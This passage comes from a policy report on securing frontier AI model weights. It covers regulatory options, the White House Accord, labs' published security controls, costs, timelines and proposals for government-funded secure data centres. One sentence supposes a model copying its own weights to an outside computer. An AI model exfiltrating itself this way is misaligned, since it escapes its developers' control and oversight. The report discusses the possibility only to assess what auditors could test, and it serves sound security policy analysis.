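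| Option | Who runs it | How it checks | What happens to a company that fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | A new institute in the Commerce Department, under a new law | Inspections, audits, quarterly risk reports and government penetration tests | Penalties, public disclosure or suspension of operations |
| Authorisation for federal use | An extension of FedRAMP, the government's approval scheme for cloud services | Outside assessor, vulnerability scans and incident reports | Loss of authorisation |
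| Industry certification | A consortium with committees for standards and disputes | Outside audit, committee review and a public register | Public disclosure or loss of the certificate |
| Self-regulation with government help | Each company | No common check | No formal penalty |

**Mandatory standards** would cover every developer of high-risk models. Mitch and colleagues rate this option highest for security and best suited to stopping attacks by states. It would also cost companies the most, could slow innovation and would need Congress to pass a law.

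**Authorisation for federal use** could start with guidance from the White House budget office and would burden only companies that want government business. But companies could decline to take part if the rules were too strict. The scheme might also miss the machines that most need checking, because the lab described earlier uses its most valuable model for internal research and might never sell it to the government.

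**Industry certification** would draw on the people who understand the systems best, and companies may take rules more seriously if they helped write them. But members can leave, so a consortium that wants every major lab to join will be tempted to set requirements that the least secure lab can meet.

**Self-regulation with government help** imposes no burden and could begin immediately. Agencies could share intelligence about attackers, help write standards, and offer AI companies their penetration testing and staff vetting services. Protection would remain uneven, because a lab under competitive pressure could do less.

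The ratings are the researchers' judgements, and nobody has tried the four options on AI companies. Still, the choice should depend on the attacker. Certification could work for SL3, because companies already have a commercial reason to protect themselves against criminals and dishonest employees. SL5 costs far more, and much of the harm from a theft by a foreign state would fall on people outside the company. A company is unlikely to spend enough to prevent that harm unless a government requires or funds the protection.

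### The White House Accord

The United States has so far chosen something close to self-regulation. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check the monitoring, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the results.

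Trump called the agreement "morally binding". The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out that it is not legally binding, carries no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise it.

The companies and the administration agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
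- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance.

The first deadline is only for hiring the auditor. Stan notes that nothing fixes when the auditors must finish.

The Accord does not define a qualified auditor either. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality, and that a firm might judge controls it had helped design. She runs a company that sells such assessments, so she has an interest in stricter rules, but the Accord does leave this gap. Kumari, in *US AI accord*, also notes that the Accord sets no single testing method.

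The Accord does not clearly cover the protection of model weights. Its controls, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and models that "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". These are all things a model might do or help someone do. None of the four commitments mentions model theft, the building or the keys. The December statement, as quoted in Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, also focuses on models' behaviour.

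A model that copied its own weights to an outside computer would be accessing technical systems in an unintended way, so an auditor could reasonably test the outbound limit. But that wording would not cover a bribed technician who copied the same weights, so a company could meet both deadlines without an auditor visiting its data centre.

The signatories could fix this without a new agreement, since they have promised to meet regularly to develop standards. They could add RAND's SL3 controls to the auditors' instructions and ask for a separate report on weight security. They would also need different auditors for part of the work, because specialists in model behaviour are unlikely to know how to test physical protections such as shielded doors.

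### Questions for an outsider to ask

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
|---|---|
| Which attackers should the facility stop? | A security plan that names the attacker class, the standard with its version and date, and every exception |
| Who approved the building? | A recent inspection report signed by someone the company cannot dismiss |
| Do the HSMs match their certificates? | The certificate, plus the firmware version that the auditor reads from each device |
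| Does every machine holding weights run approved code? | A complete attestation log that matches the chip list and a physical count |
| How fast can data leave? | Results of a recent test with a dummy model, including the time until staff noticed |
| Has anyone skilled tried to break in? | The full red-team report, with the testers' starting advantages, any limits on them and the retest results |
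| What has the company proved mathematically? | The specification and proof, which the auditor runs again on the current code |
| Could the auditor report bad news? | The contract, the auditor's other business with the company and a list of everything outside the audit |

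## How far these measures are in use, and why not further

Anthropic said in August 2026 that no frontier AI developer, itself included, could yet protect its model weights from sophisticated insiders or from states that attack through newly discovered software flaws. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's reading of the company's report, covers the statement and the related controls. Anthropic also publishes dated security goals and reports its progress on them, so outsiders can tell which measures are in place and which are only planned, which is harder to do for the other large developers.

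### What Anthropic does now

Anthropic protects its strongest models under its own standard, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). When it introduced the standard in May 2025, Anthropic reported more than 100 new controls. It had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold model weights, though it called these limits preliminary. Employees who needed the weights had to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, which expired automatically. Staff computers ran only approved programs. Anthropic also reported that 5.2% of its employees worked in security or related jobs.

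The August 2026 report lists ten controls, including the bandwidth limits, two-party approval, restrictions on where Anthropic may store data in the cloud, hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts, and monitoring for unusual activity. The company removed its caveats on six of the ten from the public version, and rud.is notes that readers can't tell which six. An outsider therefore knows that outbound bandwidth is limited but not whether the limit has exceptions.

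The "hardware security keys" on the list are small devices for logging in, not HSMs. Neither HSMs nor confidential computing appears among the ten controls or in the measures Anthropic described in 2025. Both lists are selective, so the company may use either technology without saying so.

ASL-3 also differs from RAND's similarly named SL3 in how it treats insiders. RAND designed SL3 to stop insiders as well as criminals. Anthropic's standard covers only "basic" insiders and excludes sophisticated ones, a group that includes anyone who has access to the systems that process weights or can request it temporarily. Anthropic (2026) records that the company widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025. Before then, the policy explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Two-party approval still makes theft harder for a lone engineer with access, but the company does not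 promise that ASL-3 will stop one.

### What Anthropic plans and what it has put off

In February 2026, Anthropic listed ambitious security projects it might pursue. One was a study of whether it could use confidential computing throughout a model's development (Anthropic, *Previous goals*, 2026). In April, it chose two others: a small prototype of its work under extreme security, including isolated networks, and a way to prove that a model's output came from a particular set of weights.

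In May, the company postponed the prototype's first phase by four and a half months to concentrate on strengthening ordinary security. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive.

By 19 October, Anthropic (2026) had built the prototype and was running workloads in it to measure how much it reduced productivity, but had not focused on the matching physical security. It had listed the controls it would need and begun implementing them, and it planned to run finished models in isolated environments "in the near future". The second project had produced a working check on live model output, which helps against secret changes to a model but not against copying.

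On the same day, the company added goals for the physical security of data centres, because it was building more of its own. It aims to complete "a strong majority" of its list of general security improvements by 1 July 2027. It also thinks AI could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, which would be before the improvements meant to protect that AI are due.

By February 2026, Anthropic had models in facilities for classified work, but not its best ones. Its risk report that month listed a government version of Claude running in Amazon's Secret and Top Secret clouds, where users needed at least a Secret clearance and had to connect from accredited networks. The most capable of these models was based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the stronger Claude Opus 4.6 ran in the ordinary commercial clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The stricter setting was used because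 of the questions the government would ask rather than the value of the weights.

### What the other companies have said

OpenAI described multi-person approval and restricted outgoing traffic in 2024. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that it also kept some of its technology on offline computers and blocked outgoing connections unless someone had approved them. OpenAI's formal commitments were much vaguer than these reported practices. In 2025, Nevo complained that the company had promised no concrete security measures even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

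He also criticised Google DeepMind for planning only SL2 security for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. That level would not stop a criminal gang or an insider. DeepMind's framework does call for confidential computing for its highest-risk models, according to *AI Security Priorities*, the field-wide research agenda published in July 2026. This commitment covers future models and doesn't show that DeepMind trains or runs any current model this way.

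Meta and xAI have published broader promises. Under its February 2025 framework, Meta limits access to the most dangerous models to a small number of experts and promises to protect them against theft as far as is technically feasible and commercially practicable. The second condition lets Meta decide how much security is worth paying for. xAI stated in August 2025 that its security was enough to stop a motivated thief not working for a state. This claim about present practice roughly matches the ambition of SL3, but outsiders cannot check it without knowing the controls.

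The large cloud companies all sell confidential computing. *AI Security Priorities* reports that Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to use it routinely when running models. The paper describes this work as under way, which is evidence of serious investment but does not show that frontier weights are already protected.

| Measure | Public evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
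| Several people must approve access to weights | OpenAI in 2024, Anthropic in 2025 and 2026 | In use at both |
| Limits on outgoing data | OpenAI restricts destinations; Anthropic restricts speed | In use; exceptions unknown |
| Isolated networks | Anthropic's prototype; press reports of offline computers at OpenAI | Partial or experimental |
| Confidential computing for weights | Joint projects between labs and cloud companies | In development |
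| HSMs for the keys to weights | Absent from Anthropic's published lists | Unknown |
| Facilities accredited for classified work | Government versions of Claude | In use, but not for Anthropic's best model in February 2026 |

Thiergart (2025), co-leader of the SL5 Task Force, estimated in her talk *Security* that most frontier labs were between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. She said that some labs were well below this, and that researchers' laptops sometimes still held model weights. This was her personal estimate, based on contact with the companies, and it is now a year and a half old, but nobody has published a better one for the whole industry.

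### Services that hide users' data

Confidential computing already protects some AI services used by the public. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in June 2024, and Google announced Private AI Compute in November 2025. Meta uses a similar system for AI features in WhatsApp. These services are designed so that a large model in a data centre can answer a personal question that the company's staff cannot read.

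In its version, Apple publishes the server software so that outside researchers can inspect it. The phone sends data only after checking that the server is running the published software, and it encrypts the question so that only that server can decrypt it. The server produces an answer and deletes the data.

Apple and Google would find it harder to protect model weights from their own developers than to protect users' questions from them. A question starts on the user's phone, so the company never needs a readable copy outside the protected server. But the company's engineers create, test and change the weights, and any readable copy they keep defeats the protection on the server.

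A user's question is a few kilobytes and needs protection for seconds, whereas model weights fill terabytes and stay in use for months. The software for answering questions also changes slowly enough for outsiders to review it, while researchers want to run new code on the weights every day.

Some services protect the weights from other companies, though the developer's own staff may still have access to them. These services use confidential computing, which lets a developer run its model on a customer's own servers without giving the customer a copy. A hospital, for example, could keep its patient records on site while the developer keeps its model secret.

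Customers will pay more, or choose a different supplier, to protect their own data, but few would pay extra to stop a foreign government from stealing the supplier's model. *AI Security Priorities* calls assurance that customer data is protected a competitive advantage and, in some early cases, a condition of sale.

### The case that protection lags behind the danger

When RAND's report came out in 2024, two of the people who wrote it told SecurityWeek that confidential computing should be standard for model weights. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights* reported that some of the necessary measures could take five years, which would mean 2029. More than two years after the report, the chips have improved a great deal, but no lab has publicly shown a frontier training run inside confidential computing.

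The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy consulted 21 experts in cyber and hardware security and also judged that the data centres then being built were not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. It expected power shortages and slow permits to push many of them outside the West, where they would be easier to attack. Companies were planning hundreds of billions of dollars of construction a year, so each year of delay in improving security left more data centres to rebuild later.

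*AI Security Priorities* drew on interviews with senior experts and a workshop at which 14 people from industry, government and civil society scored possible projects. Confidential computing ranked fourth for importance, partnerships between government and companies sixth, and a tamper-proof module to hold the model weights eighth.

None of the three made the separate list of the ten most cost-effective projects, which included common standards and government background checks. This suggests that a government with little money should start with other projects. It doesn't quite show that the three are poor value, because the score also fell if people were already working on a project, as they are on confidential computing.

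Some of the people who wrote the agenda work for Irregular, formerly Pattern Labs, which sells security testing and audits to AI labs. The paper discloses that Irregular could profit from several of the recommendations, including the partnerships and standards, and that its staff helped design the method. RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. The agenda's technical reasoning still deserves more weight than the exact order of its rankings.

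The agenda's most worrying figures concern time. It estimates that a lab can reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with its own money. SL5 would take at least five years and need active government support. A lab that started in July 2026 would therefore reach:

- SL3 in mid-2027
- SL4 between mid-2028 and mid-2029
- SL5 in mid-2031 at the earliest

The SL5 Task Force hopes for SL5 in 2028 or 2029, which looks optimistic beside that estimate. Even SL4 would come well after early 2027, when Anthropic thinks fully automated research is plausible. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for any developer whose models reach that point.

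### Which explanations hold up

A lack of suitable chips explains part of the delay. The accelerators specified in the SL5 draft do not exist, and the first platform to protect a whole rack entered production only in 2026. But labs have had protected eight-GPU servers for some time, and these can run many models. Two-person approval, HSMs and outbound limits need no new accelerators, so chip availability does not explain why a lab lacks them.

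The practical difficulties of confidential computing are easy to underestimate. *AI Security Priorities* lists managing keys at scale, fitting attestation into companies' software releases, and investigating faults without looking inside the protected environment. Shared tools could solve much of this, but a company that has to write them all itself will reasonably ask whether its engineers have more urgent work.

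**Slower research** is probably the main reason for avoiding isolated networks. Thiergart, who wants labs to reach SL5, said that the strict compartments of secret government programmes would reduce productivity too much to be workable in AI. She also thought government clearances were too slow for the industry, and doubted that frontier engineers would move to the desert to live beside a data centre. Anthropic's decisions in 2026 also suggest that lost productivity is the main concern. It built its prototype partly to find out how much isolation would slow its researchers, but its October update gives no figure. Publishing one would help other labs decide whether to isolate their networks.

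**Money** is a weaker explanation, at least for SL3 and much of SL4. The earlier estimates were $70 million for a secure room and $56 million for a 13% slowdown in one training run. Compared with $3 billion for 100,000 accelerators:

($70 million + $56 million) ÷ $3 billion ≈ 4%

Full shielding, guards and encrypted traffic between servers could make that cost several times higher, but a company building such a cluster could still afford it.

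Until recently, companies could reasonably cite **missing standards** as a reason for not doing more. IAPS had recommended that NIST write a standard for AI data centres, and NIST's first draft and RAND's SL3 controls both appeared in the summer of 2026. Companies now have detailed instructions for reaching SL3, but those for higher levels are still incomplete.

Suppliers have real power over chip design, as the Foundation for American Innovation found, but less over how their own staff behave. Anthropic requires companies that host its models to match its controls on logins, code review, insider threats and audit records, so a large customer can evidently negotiate such terms. Labs that own their data centres will depend less on cloud companies, but just as much on chip makers.

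The explanation that fits the largest gap, between SL3 and SL5, is that most of the damage from a theft would fall on **other people**. IAPS, Nevo and *AI Security Priorities* all make this argument. Suppose extra protection costs a lab $500 million and cuts the chance of a theft by a state from 30% to 20%. If the theft would cost the lab $2 billion and everyone else $20 billion, the expected benefits are:

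Lab: 0.1 × $2 billion = $200 million

Everyone: 0.1 × $22 billion = $2.2 billion

The lab would lose $300 million by paying for the protection, although society as a whole would gain $1.7 billion. Nevo gives an example of an attack that might cost the lab nothing. A foreign state could plant a hidden flaw in an American model and leave it unused until a war, so the lab's peacetime profits would not change.

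Competition makes the problem worse, because a lab that slows down may lose customers and staff to one that doesn't. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's policy committed the company to pausing development if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. The February 2026 version separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. SL4 is in the second group, which Anthropic says it cannot commit to unilaterally. It argues that if a careful developer paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

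The argument is plausible, though a company that makes it also benefits from it. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that the change broke promises many people had relied on. Still, if a company that publishes its safety goals and calls for SL4 won't promise to reach it alone, companies less concerned about safety are unlikely to do so voluntarily.

### Proposals for public money

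If the public gets most of the benefits, there is a good case for it to pay part of the cost. AI companies have asked for closer cooperation since at least July 2023, when Anthropic's *Frontier model security* suggested treating AI labs somewhat like banks and other critical infrastructure.

Nevo's programme is the most concrete. The government would first study whether an SL5 data centre is feasible and which existing sites it could convert. The Defense or Energy Department would then build small pilot sites that run finished models but do not train them. These could serve government users and, in an emergency, securely house a model that turned out to be dangerous after training. If the pilots worked, the government would build full-scale sites for tens of billions of dollars. It would own these sites and run them with private partners, much as it does the national laboratories.

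The programme would also gather intelligence about attackers. Every three months, the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would try to break into important AI systems, using methods that private testers don't have.

The programme would not require companies to adopt SL5 immediately, so the objection that security slows research would not apply until someone decided to put SL5 into effect. The productivity losses would then come all at once, which is another reason to practise with prototypes first.

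Governments could also use less expensive incentives. Thiergart suggested giving companies access to cheaper power, or exemptions from building regulations, if they reached a certain level of security. Power is scarce enough that access to it could persuade companies that would ignore a subsidy. But the government would need a reliable way to check each company's security, or it would reward companies that only had good paperwork.

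The pilot sites are the best of these ideas. The government could build from RAND's 2026 design, and a site that runs finished models avoids the hardest problems of daily research. The full-scale sites are a much larger gamble. If they take five years, they will open after the period that worries the labs most, and taxpayers will have paid tens of billions to protect some of the world's richest companies. The government should at least ask the companies that use the sites to share the cost.

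### The case for doing less

Some critics doubt that protecting model weights is worth so much effort when nearly equal models are free to download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) put the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, about three months behind the best closed models sold to the public. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) found a larger gap in cybersecurity.

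A short lead reduces the value of stealing a model already on sale, but the leading labs also have stronger unreleased models, so a thief inside the lab could gain more than the three-month lead. A short lead also makes protection easier, because the weights need to stay secret only until others catch up. At the 1-megabit limit described earlier, an exact copy of the example model would take about six months to send out, although a compressed copy could take less than a month.

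Thiergart's main reply is that two countries have more reason to sabotage each other's work when they are level and both close to automating AI research, because a few lost weeks might decide which one leads. On that view, a smaller lead makes it less important to keep the weights secret and more important to protect the training run. Confidential computing and HSMs help least with protecting the run, so the critics have a point about where the money should go.

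**Distillation** offers another way around locked weights. *Detecting and Preventing Distillation Attacks* (2026), a post by Anthropic, accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of sending Claude more than 16 million requests through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

16,000,000 ÷ 24,000 ≈ 670 requests per account

A busy customer might send as many, which helps explain why the accounts were hard to spot. In September 2026, Anthropic reported another campaign, this time against one of its newer and stronger models, according to WDBO. A few contractors also used an improperly obtained access key to reach a restricted model, Claude Mythos Preview, for about two weeks without touching its weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

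*AI Security Priorities* acknowledges that even a perfect tamper-proof module would not prevent distillation, in which someone imitates a model through its answers. But distillation produces only an approximation, takes further training and depends on access that the owner can cut off, whereas a stolen copy is exact and permanent. Preventing distillation could also make theft more tempting, and Anthropic expects attackers to take more interest in the weights as it closes the easier routes.

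The same reply works less well for leaked ideas, which are harder to protect than weights. Protecting weights still seriously hinders a country with few advanced chips, because it cannot make full use of a stolen training method. A country with plenty of chips can, so research is worth more to it than weights, and a lab that protects only its weights leaves that research exposed.

Other critics argue that **no building can keep out a top intelligence service**. IAPS itself notes that foreign spies frequently break into high-security government systems. RAND's experts were divided, and nobody has tested an SL5 site because none exists. Yet even imperfect protection stops many weaker attackers and forces the strongest to take more time and more risks. Thiergart thought labs could still reach SL5 if they tried very hard, and was sure they could at least make attacks much more expensive. Governments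 should judge the spending by whether it makes attacks more expensive, since that is easier to defend than a promise of security against every state.

The last objection is that **secrecy also limits outside scrutiny**. Isolated networks and short access lists make it harder for independent researchers to test a model or examine how a company trained it. The missing caveats on Anthropic's controls already show some of this. A company could also use security as an excuse to hide embarrassing results, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the security concern was real.

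Labs can reduce this conflict by letting in a few vetted outsiders. Anthropic has promised to place independent evaluators inside the company and plans to publish a policy proposal on this by 15 December 2026. If each person has a 0.1% chance of being recruited each year, as assumed earlier, adding three evaluators to an access list of 30 people would raise the yearly chance that a foreign service recruits someone on it from 3.0% to 3.2%. That small added risk is worth accepting to have people inside who don't work for the lab, provided that they remain free to publish what they find.
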